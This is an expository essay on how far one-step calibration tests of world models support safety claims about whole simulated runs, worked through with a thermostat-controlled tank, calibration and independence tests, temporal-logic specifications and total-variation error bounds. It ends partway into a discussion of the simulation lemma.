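# One-step calibration and the adequacy of multi-step world-model rollouts

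## World models, rollouts and safety claims about whole runs

A *world model* gives a probability distribution over a system's next state, given the system's present state (or its history) and an action. Engineers and AI researchers use world models to plan, to train controllers on simulated experience, and to see what a controller would do before connecting it to real equipment. These uses usually need more than one step of prediction, so users feed the model's output back in as its next input, repeatedly, to produce a simulated run of perhaps hundreds or thousands of steps. Safety requirements mostly apply to whole runs. For example, a temperature may have to stay under its limit all night, or a vehicle may have to arrive without having hit anything.

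Single steps are much easier to test than whole runs. A tester can start the model from a recorded state and compare its prediction for the next state with what happened. A model can do well on this test and still give badly wrong probabilities for events over a long run. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety, because errors can accumulate over an imagined trajectory and a planner searching for good outcomes tends to favour actions whose results the model overestimates.

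In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and proposed a definition in terms of compressing physical experience. The functional definition is enough for questions of safety, and it covers a two-line equation as well as a large neural network.

### Kernel, policy and rollout

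Consider a tank of liquid with a heating element and a thermostat. Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, use a room with a heater as their running example, and the same equation will do for the tank. Let $x_k$ be the temperature at step $k$ in degrees Celsius, and let $u_k$ be 1 if the heater is on and 0 if it is off. Then

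$$x_{k+1} = (1-\theta-\gamma u_k)\,x_k + \gamma\, x_h u_k + \theta\, x_e + R\,\varsigma_k .$$

Here $\theta = 0.4$ sets how fast heat leaks to the surroundings, which are at $x_e = -1$, and $\gamma = 0.5$ sets how fast it flows from the heater, which is at $x_h = 50$. The last term is noise, equal to $R = 0.6$ times a fresh draw $\varsigma_k$ from a standard normal distribution. The next temperature is $0.6x_k - 0.4$ plus noise with the heater off, and $0.1x_k + 24.6$ plus noise with it on.

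The *transition kernel* assigns to each state and action a distribution over next states. We write $P(B \mid x, u)$ for the probability that the next state is in the set $B$ when the current state is $x$ and the action is $u$. For the tank, the kernel is a normal distribution with the mean just described and standard deviation 0.6. If the tank is at 15 degrees and the heater is on, the next temperature has mean 26.1 degrees.

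A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule that picks the action. The thermostat's policy is to heat below 20 degrees and otherwise not. Putting the policy into the kernel gives the *closed loop*, which has no free choices left in it:

$$x_{k+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_k, \pi(x_k)).$$

A world model supplies an estimate $\hat P$ of the true kernel $P$. A *rollout* is a trajectory sampled from that estimate. If the tank starts at 15 degrees, the thermostat switches the heater on, and a draw from $\hat P(\cdot \mid 15, \text{on})$ might be 26.4. That draw becomes the present state, the thermostat switches the heater off, the new mean is 15.4, and the next draw might be 15.0. The steps in this example are long, so the temperature alternates between roughly 26 and roughly 15 degrees. Repeating this process $n$ times gives a rollout with *horizon* $n$, in which every input state after the first is one the model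 produced.

Most real systems are only partly observable. A tank's log may include the temperature but not the scale building up on the heating element. A world model of such a system condenses the history of observations and actions into an internal state. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting how well a task will go and still differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. In the formulas that follow, "state" means whatever the model carries from one step to the next.

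### Calibration on single steps

*One-step calibration* means that the probabilities a model gives for the next state match the observed frequencies when each prediction starts from real data. The simplest check is *coverage*, the fraction of outcomes that fall inside the intervals the model predicted for them. For the tank at 15 degrees with the heater on, the central 90% interval runs from about 25.1 to 27.1. Each recorded step has its own interval, and if the model is calibrated, about 90% of the readings will fall inside theirs. Coverage of 70% would mean the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

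One interval level is a thin test, though. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, observed that a series of good 90% intervals leaves open whether the intervals at other levels are any good. They proposed testing the entire distribution through the *probability integral transform*, which is the predicted cumulative probability of what actually happened:

$$z_t = \int_{-\infty}^{y_t} \hat p_t(u)\,du .$$

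Here $\hat p_t$ is the model's predicted density for step $t$ and $y_t$ is the reading. Suppose the prediction is centred on 26.1 with standard deviation 0.6 and the reading is 26.7. That is one standard deviation above the mean, so $z_t$ is about 0.84. If the model is calibrated, a tenth of the readings fall below the predicted tenth percentile, half fall below the predicted median, and so on for every percentile. The $z$ values are then uniform between 0 and 1, so their histogram should be flat. If the predictions are too narrow, the values pile up at both ends, and if they are too wide, the values pile up in the middle.

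Diebold and colleagues proved that if each predicted density equals the true density *given the history up to that point*, the $z$ values are uniform and independent of one another. They recommend checking these properties separately, since a flat histogram shows only uniformity. To check independence, they plot correlations between $z$ values at different times. They repeat this for the squares, cubes and fourth powers of the deviations from the mean, because a model may get the average right but miss, for example, the way volatile periods cluster.

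The tank shows why the second half matters. Suppose a model ignores the present temperature and always predicts the long-run mixture, with half the probability near 15 degrees and half near 26. Its central 90% interval runs from about 14.4 to 26.9, and 90% of readings fall in it. Its histogram is also flat. But cold readings give $z$ values below one half and hot readings give values above it, so the series alternates between low and high at every step, and a plot of correlations clearly shows the failure. Forecasters call the weaker property *unconditional* calibration and the stronger one *conditional* calibration. Diebold (2021), in *Unconditional and Conditional Density Forecast Calibration*, stressed again, more than twenty years after the original result, that checking unconditional calibration does not establish conditional calibration.

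### From one step to a distribution over runs

The link between single steps and whole runs is a product. If the present state contains everything relevant about the past, the joint density of a run is

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid x_0,\pi) = \prod_{k=0}^{n-1} p(x_{k+1}\mid x_k,\pi(x_k)).$$

If it does not, the same formula holds with each factor conditioned on the whole history. This joint distribution is the *trajectory distribution*. The kernel, the starting state and the policy together determine it uniquely, as Schmid and Lygeros (2022) set out in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*.

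An exactly correct one-step kernel gives exactly correct probabilities for everything that can happen in $n$ steps. But no learned model of a real system has an exactly correct kernel. The kernels people have passed some tests, on average, over the states in some data set, and a rollout applies such a kernel $n$ times, at states the model itself generates.

### Properties of a run

A *trajectory property* is a statement that is true or false of a whole run. The most familiar kind is staying safe. Let $A$ be the set of safe states, and let $\mathbb{1}_A(x)$ equal 1 if $x$ is in $A$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying these indicators along a run gives 1 if every state was safe and 0 if any was not, so the probability of staying safe for $n$ steps is the expected value of the product. Schmid and Lygeros compute it backwards from the end of the run. Write $V_k(x)$ for the probability of remaining safe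 from step $k$ onwards, starting at $x$. Then

$$V_n(x) = \mathbb{1}_A(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \mathbb{1}_A(x)\int V_{k+1}(x')\,P(dx'\mid x,\pi(x)).$$

If the current state is unsafe, the probability of a safe run is zero. Otherwise, it is the probability of staying safe from the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Applying this rule $n$ times gives $V_0(x_0)$, the probability that the whole run is safe. With a large neural model, the integral usually can't be computed exactly, so people sample many rollouts and estimate the probability from the fraction that are safe.

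Suppose the tank must never exceed 28 degrees, and each heating step has a probability of about 0.001 of taking it over the limit. In a run of 1,000 steps, 500 of which are heating steps, the probability of at least one breach is nearly 40%.

Another common requirement, called *reach-avoid*, is to reach a goal before failing. The run must enter a goal set $G$ at some step, and every state up to then must lie in the safe set $A$. For example, the tank should warm up to 25 degrees without first passing 28. A similar backward recursion works, with the value fixed at 1 inside $G$ and at 0 outside $A$.

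Some requirements depend on several readings in a row. For example, a seal on the tank might tolerate one reading above 20 degrees but fail after $k$ consecutive ones. You can't tell from a single temperature whether that has happened, so the state also has to record something about earlier readings. The standard method is to add a counter that goes up by one at each reading above 20 degrees, returns to zero at any other reading, and stops permanently when it reaches $k$. The requirement then becomes an ordinary safety property, "the counter never reaches $k$". Lavaei and colleagues describe the general version, in which a small finite automaton reads the run one label at a time and accepts or rejects it.

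The lazy model also gets streaks wrong, even though its coverage was perfect. The real tank alternates, so it is almost certain never to give two hot readings in a row. The lazy model treats each reading as an independent coin toss between hot and cold, so it gives a probability of only 14% that ten steps will pass without two hot readings in a row.

Engineers write such requirements in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Its operators include $\Box$ ("always"), $\Diamond$ ("eventually"), $\bigcirc$ ("at the next step") and $\mathsf{U}$ ("until"), and a superscript such as $\leq n$ limits them to the first $n$ steps. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds a bound on probability. Its main operator, as Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, explains it to students, wraps a condition on paths in a threshold:

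$$\mathsf{P}_{\geq 0.99}\,[\,\Box^{\leq n} A\,], \qquad \mathsf{P}_{\geq 0.95}\,[\,A\ \mathsf{U}^{\leq n}\, G\,].$$

The first formula requires a probability of at least 0.99 that the run stays in $A$ for $n$ steps, and the second requires a probability of at least 0.95 that it stays in $A$ until it reaches $G$. The streak property has the form of the first formula once the state includes the counter.

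A PCTL formula is either true or false, so near the threshold a small change in probability can change the result. Starting at 15 degrees, the tank stays below 28 degrees for 20 steps with a probability of about 0.9905, which meets the requirement of 0.99. If the noise in the real tank had a standard deviation of 0.62 instead of 0.60, the probability would be about 0.987 and the requirement would not be met.

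### Guarantees relative to a model

Much of the recent interest in these questions comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for highly capable or safety-critical AI systems, and that developers should provide a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and PCTL is one of the languages the paper suggests for it. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The world model can return a set of distributions when too little is known to justify a single one, and the verifier's output can range from a formal proof to an estimate that converges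 with more computation.

The guarantee holds only relative to the model. The specification is a function $\psi(\pi, m)$ that takes a policy $\pi$ and a world model $m$ and returns a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or bounds. Because the real system does not appear in the formula, even a flawless proof that $\psi(\pi, m)$ is at least 0.99 is a proof about $m$. It applies to the real tank, car or power grid only to the extent that $m$ gives nearly the right probability for the property in question.

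Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution where feasible. They offer $(1-\epsilon)^n$ as a simple estimate of how a guarantee weakens when the model has probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step. They also reply to the objection that no model can handle chaotic systems, and they want monitors that detect signs of an inaccurate model during operation and hand control to a trustworthy backup.

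The accuracy of the world model has since become more important. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that grew out of this line of thought. In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund specialised AI systems for the work, because general AI models were improving so fast that it expected them to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. It turned instead to broader tools for mathematical assurance (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. One of those assumptions is that the world model is accurate, which can't be established by proof and needs evidence from the real system.

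There is far more evidence about single steps than about whole runs. A log of 100,000 steps contains 100,000 transitions for testing one-step predictions. Cut into separate runs of 1,000 steps, it contains only 100 runs, too few to learn much about a failure that should happen once in 1,000 runs. People defending a safety claim would therefore like to argue from single steps. But a claim about whole runs requires *trajectory-level adequacy*, meaning that the model's probabilities for the trajectory properties of interest are close enough to the true ones for the intended use. Which evidence, about single steps or about whole runs, is enough to support such a claim?

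## What a passed one-step calibration test establishes

In one ideal case, evidence about single steps is all anyone needs. Suppose that, after every history the closed loop can produce, the model's distribution for the next state is exactly the true one. Let $p$ be the true density and $\hat p$ the model's, and start both from the same state $x_0$. They agree about the first step by assumption. If they agree about the first $k$ steps, then

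$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat p(x_1,\dots,x_{k+1}\mid x_0) &= \hat p(x_1,\dots,x_k\mid x_0)\;\hat p(x_{k+1}\mid x_0,\dots,x_k)\\
&= p(x_1,\dots,x_k\mid x_0)\;p(x_{k+1}\mid x_0,\dots,x_k),
\end{aligned}
$$

which is the true density for the first $k+1$ steps. By induction they agree at every horizon. The probability of a trajectory property is the integral of this density over all the runs that have the property, so the model gets that right too, however long the run or rare the event.

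The proof requires the one-step distribution to be correct after each history separately. Nobody can check that directly, because a long history of real-valued readings never occurs twice. Testers therefore pool predictions made after many different histories and compare the stated probabilities with the observed frequencies. If the model is too optimistic after some histories and too pessimistic after others, the errors can cancel in the pool but need not cancel in a rollout.

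### A calibrated model that misses a near-certain failure

The lazy tank model predicted too many streaks of hot readings, but the same mistake can also hide a danger. For example, a machine might be hot 10% of the time. If it is hot now, it stays hot at the next step with probability 0.9, and if it is normal, it becomes hot with probability 1/90. The 10% share stays constant because the machine heats up on $0.9 \times 1/90 = 1\%$ of steps and cools down on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$.

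Suppose a model forecasts a 10% chance that the machine will be hot at every step, regardless of what the machine is doing. The machine is hot on 10% of steps, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

Now suppose the machine fails if it is hot for five steps running, and the safety claim covers 1,000 steps. Count an episode whenever a normal step is followed by at least five hot ones. (A run that opens with five hot steps also counts.) An episode can begin at any step from the 2nd to the 996th, which makes 995 places, plus the opening. In the model every step is an independent draw, so the expected number of episodes is

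$$995 \times 0.9 \times 0.1^5 + 0.1^5 \approx 0.009.$$

In the real machine, the first hot step has probability 1/90 after a normal one, but each of the next four has probability 0.9:

$$995 \times 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{90} \times 0.9^4 + 0.1 \times 0.9^4 \approx 6.6.$$

The probability of at least one episode can't exceed the expected number, so the risk of failure under the model is below 1%. For the real machine, treating episodes as independent gives a probability of about $e^{-6.6} \approx 0.001$ that none occurs. The exact calculation, using the counter and the backward recursion for staying safe, gives 0.0007, so the true risk is over 99.9%.

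Forecasters call this kind of model *climatological*, after the weather forecaster who gives the long-run average every day. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares it with an ideal weather model that uses all current information. The two are equally good as judged by the flatness of their histograms, and differ only in the information behind their forecasts.

Astronomers have run the comparison on a large scale. *Evaluation of Probabilistic Photometric Redshift Estimation Approaches for the Rubin Observatory Legacy Survey of Space and Time* (Schmidt, Malz and colleagues, 2020) compares eleven programs that estimate a galaxy's redshift (a proxy for its distance) from its brightness in several colours. Each program returns a probability distribution for each galaxy. The control, trainZ, ignores the galaxy and always returns the distribution of redshifts in the training set.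 It beat all eleven programs on every measure based on the probability integral transform, a result the paper calls alarming. But trainZ came last on a squared-error score for individual densities, with −0.83 against the best program's −10.60 (lower is better).

A common fix for a badly calibrated model is to stretch or squeeze its predicted percentiles until the histogram is flat. This fix leaves the lazy model unchanged because its histogram is already flat. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, make the related point that a correction estimated once from a whole sample corrects the average error, but is inaccurate whenever the current error differs from that average.

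### Conditioning on the state

The remedy is to group transitions by their starting state instead of pooling them all. In a log of 1,000 transitions, about 100 start with the machine hot. The model predicts that 10 of those will lead to another hot step, but about 90 do. The standard deviation of that count under the model is 3, so even a simple test would detect the difference.

Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts: A Comment*, gives a general form of this check. Let $z$ be the transform of the next reading, $q$ any level between 0 and 1, and $g$ any function of the information available when the model made its prediction. The forecast is exactly right given that information if and only if

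$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{1}\{z \le q\} - q)\; g(\text{information})\big] = 0$$

for every $q$ and every $g$. The ordinary histogram uses only $g = 1$. Splitting the log by the machine's present state means using a $g$ that is 1 when the machine is hot and 0 otherwise, and the lazy model fails at once. A real test can try only a limited set of functions $g$, though, and passing it establishes that the model is right on average over the groups those functions pick out. I think this is the most useful way to read any calibration result: ask which groups the tester looked at separately.

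For one or two variables, bins are enough. *Improving Generalization and Uncertainty Quantification of Photometric Redshift Models* (2026) recommends them for galaxies because the pooled histogram can be flat even when calibration is poor. But the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten sensors with five bins each make almost ten million cells, and a log of 100,000 transitions leaves nearly all of them empty. The alternative is to learn how $z$ is distributed at each input by sharing information between similar states. *Towards Instance-Wise Calibration* (2022) describes one such method, Cal-PIT, which then uses the learned distribution to correct the forecast. It can turn a forecast with one peak into one with several, and its developers used it to recalibrate trainZ. It can't provide evidence about regions with no data, where the result depends on how the learner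 extrapolates.

Scores can also expose a lazy model. A *proper* scoring rule has its best expected value when the forecaster reports the true distribution. One example is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. On the machine, the lazy model's log score averages −0.325 per step and the true kernel's averages −0.087. Tsyplakov prefers such comparisons to tests because they work whatever kind of error the model makes. But they require a better model to compare with, so someone who has only the lazy model can't tell that −0.325 is a poor score.

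### Testing for independence

A tester who doesn't know which variable to condition on can check whether the $z$ values are independent of one another. Rosenblatt's *Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (1952) shows that if several random quantities are put in some order and each is replaced with its cumulative probability given the ones before it, the results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Diebold and colleagues proved that the $z$ values of correct forecasts have this property. If the forecast is right given the history, $z_t$ is uniform whatever the history was. The earlier $z$ values are functions of that history, so they don't help predict $z_t$.

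For continuous readings the converse is also true, as Tsyplakov points out. The readings up to any step can be recovered from the $z$ values up to that step. So if the $z$ values are all uniform and *jointly* independent, each forecast must have been right given the past readings, which is what the chain-rule proof requires. One-step data can therefore establish, in principle, that a model's distribution over runs is right. But joint independence rules out every possible pattern among any number of readings, and practical tests check for only a few.

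Checking $z$ for correlations catches the common cases. In *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (1998), the journal version of their proposal, Diebold, Gunther and Tay simulated 8,000 values of a process that alternates between calm and volatile periods, as share prices do. They estimated the overall distribution from the first 4,000 values and used it as the forecast for each of the remaining 4,000. The histogram of $z$ was almost perfectly flat, but the correlations between squared deviations of $z$ clearly showed that the forecast did not account for the changes in volatility.

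The hot machine's readings are only hot or normal, so the transform needs a random element to be uniform. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, recommends adding one for any discrete outcome. Under the lazy model, a normal reading gets a random $z$ between 0 and 0.9, and a hot reading gets one between 0.9 and 1. The pooled values are uniform, but the correlation between neighbouring values is 0.24. With 1,000 readings, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation beyond 0.06.

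There is also a test designed for yes-or-no events, which Christoffersen proposed in 1998 and *Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks* (2025) uses for days with large financial losses. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times state $i$ is followed by state $j$, with 1 for hot and 0 for normal. Let $\pi$ be the overall fraction of transitions that end hot, $\pi_0$ the fraction among those that start normal, and $\pi_1$ the fraction among those that start hot. The statistic compares how well one rate and two rates explain the data:

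$$LR = -2\ln\frac{(1-\pi)^{n_{00}+n_{10}}\,\pi^{\,n_{01}+n_{11}}}{(1-\pi_0)^{n_{00}}\,\pi_0^{\,n_{01}}\,(1-\pi_1)^{n_{10}}\,\pi_1^{\,n_{11}}}.$$

If successive steps are independent, the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. A typical log of 1,000 transitions from the machine has $n_{00}=890$, $n_{01}=n_{10}=10$ and $n_{11}=90$, which gives a statistic of about 475.

Dependence also distorts tests of uniformity. Because hot steps come in clusters, the number of them in 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 39, compared with 9.5 if the steps were independent. A tester who assumes independence will often reject the figure of 10%, even though it is correct. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) introduces three uniformity tests that allow for dependence among the values. Such a test still checks only uniformity, so it should pass the lazy model, and the tester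 has to examine the dependence separately.

When the state has several components, such as temperature and pressure, the transform handles them one at a time, conditioning each on the ones before it. Rosenblatt noted that $k$ components can be ordered in $k!$ ways, and that an experimenter might try them all and keep the most convenient result. Dovern and Manner (2020) confirmed that one can manipulate the results of the established tests by reordering the variables, and derived tests whose results don't depend on the order.

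### Errors that pass both tests

Some dependence involves more than two readings. Suppose a different machine runs in cycles of three steps. A fair coin toss decides whether it is hot or normal at each of the first two steps, and it is hot at the third exactly when the first two were the same. Each step is hot half the time, and any two steps are independent. A model that treats every step as a separate fair coin toss will therefore pass any test that uses readings only two at a time. These tests include correlation plots and the formal test in *Multivariate Specification Tests Based on a Dynamic Rosenblatt Transform* (2018), which checks uniformity and pairwise independence together. But the machine is hot for a whole cycle with probability 1/4, and the model gives 1/8. The probability of ten cycles without a fully hot one is about 6%, and the model gives 26%.

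Tests can miss dependence even between neighbouring values. Tsyplakov constructs a series by converting the present value to a number between 0 and 1, multiplying it by a large integer and keeping only the fractional part. That fraction, converted back to a normal scale with a little noise added, is the next value. Someone who knows the rule can predict each value closely from the last, but ordinary tests detect no dependence and would accept a forecast that ignores the present value. Tsyplakov admits the example is artificial, and I wouldn't expect many machines to behave like this, but it shows that a clean correlation plot doesn't prove independence.

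A more practical worry is memory that isn't in the tested series at all. Tsyplakov's converse guarantees a forecast that is right given the past of *that series*. If a second variable also affects what happens next, such as coolant pressure, the temperature forecasts can have perfectly independent and uniform transforms and still be wrong given the pressure. This does no harm to claims about temperature alone while the same policy runs. It matters as soon as the safety claim involves pressure, or a new controller starts to react to it. (An unknown constant that persists through a run causes a related problem, since its effect is shared by all the steps.)

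A model can also pass the test while being wrong in states the data seldom visit. If a state makes up one step in 2,000, the model's predictions there can be entirely wrong and shift any pooled frequency by at most 0.0005. Yet failures tend to begin in unusual states, and a change of policy can make a rare state common. The tank's thermostat heats only below 20 degrees, so its log contains no example of heating at 25. The true equation gives a mean of 27.1 degrees for the next reading after heating at 25, and a probability of about 7% of exceeding the limit of 28. A model that had learned to predict about 26.1 whenever the heater is on would put that probability below 0.1%. No test on the log could distinguish this model from the true equation for heating at 25 degrees, and a planner using the model would underestimate the risk of heating there.

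Even when the policy stays the same, a rollout can move away from the kind of data the model was trained on, because the model takes its own output as input. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured this for GPT-2, an early language model by OpenAI. On real text, its uncertainty about the next word was equivalent to choosing among 23.7 equally likely words. On text it had generated itself, the figure rose to 61.2. The figure would have stayed level if the model had matched real text over long stretches. Measuring uncertainty only on real text would not have revealed the rise.

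A one-step calibration test can also miss errors in the probability of rare events if the sample is too small. Suppose a model predicts a failure probability of one in a million per step, but the true probability is one in 100,000. Over 10,000 steps, the true risk of failure is about 10%, while the model predicts 1%. A log of 100,000 transitions has a 37% chance of containing no failures, in which case even a perfect test would find no evidence against the model.

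The same problem affects tests of current video world models. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) used six such models to generate 32 clips of each of nine scenes with random outcomes, then compared the outcomes with the known odds. In 28 of the 44 cases with enough usable clips, the outcomes were significantly miscalibrated, and one model's dice always landed on the same face. The paper treats the other 16 cases as inconclusive, because its test assumes calibration and can only give evidence against it. In the roulette scene, the ball should land on green once in 37 spins, so 32 clips should contain 0.86 greens on average. A perfect model would produce none about 42% of the time, and its results would then look just like those of a model that could never produce green.

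### Forecasts several steps ahead

One response is to test longer forecasts directly, starting each from a recorded state and checking the reading 10 or 100 steps later. Shahid and Fleming (2025) observe in *HopCast* that models trained on single steps can be calibrated one step ahead but still need a sound way of carrying uncertainty forward to be calibrated over several. Testing at longer lead times can show whether they have one. The transforms of correct forecasts are still uniform at these lead times but no longer independent, so the independence test has to change, as do the ordinary uniformity tests, which assume independent values.

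Suppose a quantity changes by an independent random shock at each step, $x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$. The best forecast two steps ahead is centred on the present value, and its error is $\varepsilon_{t+1}+\varepsilon_{t+2}$. The forecast made one step later has error $\varepsilon_{t+2}+\varepsilon_{t+3}$. Both errors contain $\varepsilon_{t+2}$, which was unknown when either forecast was made, so the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the transforms one of about 0.48, even though the forecast distributions are exactly right. At lead time $h$, neighbouring forecasts share $h-1$ shocks, and in this example the correlation between their errors is $(h-1)/h$. Applying the one-step test to these multi-step forecasts would reject a correct model.

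Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the series of transforms into $h$ sub-series when forecasts are $h$ steps ahead. The first is $z_1, z_{1+h}, z_{1+2h}$ and so on, the second is $z_2, z_{2+h}$ and so on. By the time the model issues the forecast used to compute $z_{1+h}$, the reading used to compute $z_1$ is already known, so for a correct model the values within each sub-series are independent. The tester runs a separate test on each sub-series at significance level $\alpha/h$ and rejects the model if it fails any of them. The total chance of rejecting a correct model is then at most $\alpha$.

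Splitting the data this way reduces statistical power. At a lead time of 100 steps, a log of 100,000 readings becomes 100 sub-series of about 1,000, each tested at level 0.0005 if the overall level is 0.05. Diebold and colleagues thought this acceptable for the huge data sets of finance, but small samples may leave little to test. *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, had only 26 observations for its combined forecasts one quarter ahead and 12 for those eight quarters ahead, and warned against putting much weight on the results.

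A model can also pass at a long lead time and still get sequences of readings wrong. If the first machine is hot now, the probability that it is hot $k$ steps later is $0.1 + 0.9 \times (8/9)^k$, which falls to 10.8% by $k = 40$. If it starts out normal, the probability at 40 steps is 9.9%. The lazy model gives 10% in both cases, so it is nearly right even after conditioning on the present state. Yet it underestimates the risk of failure by a factor of more than 100. The test misses this error because it checks one distant reading by itself, while the probability of five hot steps in a row depends on how neighbouring readings are related. This is why people also compare whole runs.

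## From one-step error to error in a trajectory property

Calibration is agreement on average, so a calibration result alone puts no limit on the error in a rollout. A limit requires a measure of how far the model's next-state distribution is from the true one at each state separately. The usual choice is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

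$$d(x) = \sup_B \big|P(B\mid x,\pi(x)) - \hat P(B\mid x,\pi(x))\big| .$$

For the machine that is hot on 10% of steps and the model that always forecasts 10%, the distance $d$ is 0.8 when the machine is hot and about 0.089 when it is normal. The average distance over all steps is 0.16, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

### Running the system and the model side by side

Suppose that $d(x) \le e$ at every state, and that two runs start from the same state, one following the true kernel and the other following the model. If you plot the two next-state densities on the same axes, the area lying under both curves is $1 - d(x)$, which is at least $1-e$. The two next states can therefore be drawn together, using a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the shared area. On heads, both runs get the same state, drawn from the shared part. On tails, each run's state comes from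 what is left of its own distribution. Each run on its own still has exactly the right distribution. This joint construction is called a *coupling*.

Repeat this for as long as the runs are together, and let them continue separately once they split. After $n$ steps they are still identical with probability at least $(1-e)^n$. If they are identical, a trajectory property is true of both or of neither. The probabilities of a property $\varphi$ can therefore differ by no more than the chance that the runs have split:

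$$\big|P(\varphi) - \hat P(\varphi)\big| \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^n \;\le\; ne .$$

The argument assumes only that the first $n$ steps determine whether $\varphi$ holds, so it covers safety, reach-avoid and streak properties. Abate, Redig and Tkachev (2013), in *On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation*, prove the result for kernels that depend on the whole history, as those of a world model with memory do. The distance must then be at most $e$ after every history. If the error is $e_k$ at step $k$, the product of the terms $1-e_k$ replaces $(1-e)^n$. Earlier bounds added the errors, so for long enough runs they exceeded the largest possible difference.

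The coupling also makes precise the estimate $(1-\epsilon)^n$ that Dalrymple and colleagues give in a footnote, if we count the model as "wrong" at a step when the two runs split there. If the verifier has shown that the model's probability of safety is exactly 1, the true probability is at least $(1-e)^n$, as in the footnote. If the verifier has shown only 0.99, we have to subtract the possible error, $1-(1-e)^n$, from 0.99. With $e = 0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, this gives a lower bound of about 0.895.

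### An error budget

The table gives the most that one-step error can add to the risk of failure, in percentage points, according to $1-(1-e)^n$.

| One-step error $e$ | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63.4 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |
| 0.001 | 9.5 | 63.2 | over 99.9 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 63.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Dividing the tolerable error by the number of steps gives the required $e$. For example, keeping the error in the probability of failure to at most 0.001 over 1,000 steps requires $e$ to be about 0.000001.

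That figure is hard to establish by testing. To show with 95% confidence that one specified event has a probability below one in a million, a tester needs about three million transitions in which it never happens. A log of 100,000 transitions is thirty times too short. Bounding total variation distance is harder still, because it covers every event at once and the log usually contains only one next state for each recorded state, which is little evidence of a whole distribution.

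### How tight the bound is

No tighter bound can hold for all systems. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) shows this with two processes, one that never fails and one that fails with probability $e$ at each step. The processes' one-step distributions are a distance $e$ apart, and their probabilities of failing within $n$ steps are 0 and $1-(1-e)^n$, so the difference between these probabilities equals the bound at every horizon. A world model could realistically be wrong in this way by leaving out a rare failure.

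Most one-step errors change a trajectory property by far less than the bound allows. Suppose the tank's noise has a standard deviation of 0.62 and the model's noise has 0.60. The total variation distance is then about 0.016 at every state, and over 20 steps the bound allows an error of 27 percentage points. The probability of staying below 28 degrees actually changes by about 0.4 percentage points. The bound is about 70 times too large because it counts every split as a possible failure, while most splits in the tank are between two harmless temperatures.

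A world model's states are often nothing like those of the system it models, so it may make no sense to ask whether a run of each is in the same state. Bian and Abate instead compare states by their *labels*, the facts that a safety claim mentions, such as "above 28 degrees". Two states match to within $e$ if they have the same label and the probability of moving from either one into any set of states is at most $e$ greater than the probability of moving from the other into states matching that set. The same bound then holds for sequences of labels. In one case study, they model a resort's weather, where the chance of rain depends on a continuous humidity variable, and replace the humidity with 1,000 discrete levels. The simplified model gives a probability of 0.3654 for two rainy days in a row within the next three, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact probability is 0.3658,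 so the actual error is 0.0004, about a seventh of the guaranteed maximum.

An alternative definition of matching in the literature tests only sets that already contain all the matches of their own members. Bian and Abate show that this test is too weak, using a chain of states in which each is within $e$ of the next but the first and last have nothing in common. For any $e$ above zero, two starting states can pass the test even though one is certain to reach a given label within two steps and the other is certain not to.

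Total variation distance also measures how well someone could tell two processes apart from a single run. If both processes are equally likely to have produced the run, the best possible guess is right with probability one half plus half the total variation distance between their distributions over runs. With $e = 0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, this probability is at most 54.8%, hardly better than a coin toss, even though the model's predicted risk of failure could be nearly ten percentage points too low.

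### Rewards and the simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the problem. A designer there usually wants to know the total reward a policy will earn, and the *simulation lemma*, introduced by Kearns and Singh in 2002, limits the error in that total when a model has replaced the real system. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let a discount factor $\gamma$ shrink the value of each later step. If the model has the rewards right, the lemma limits the error to

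$$\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

(Papers in this field often state the one-step error as the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance.)

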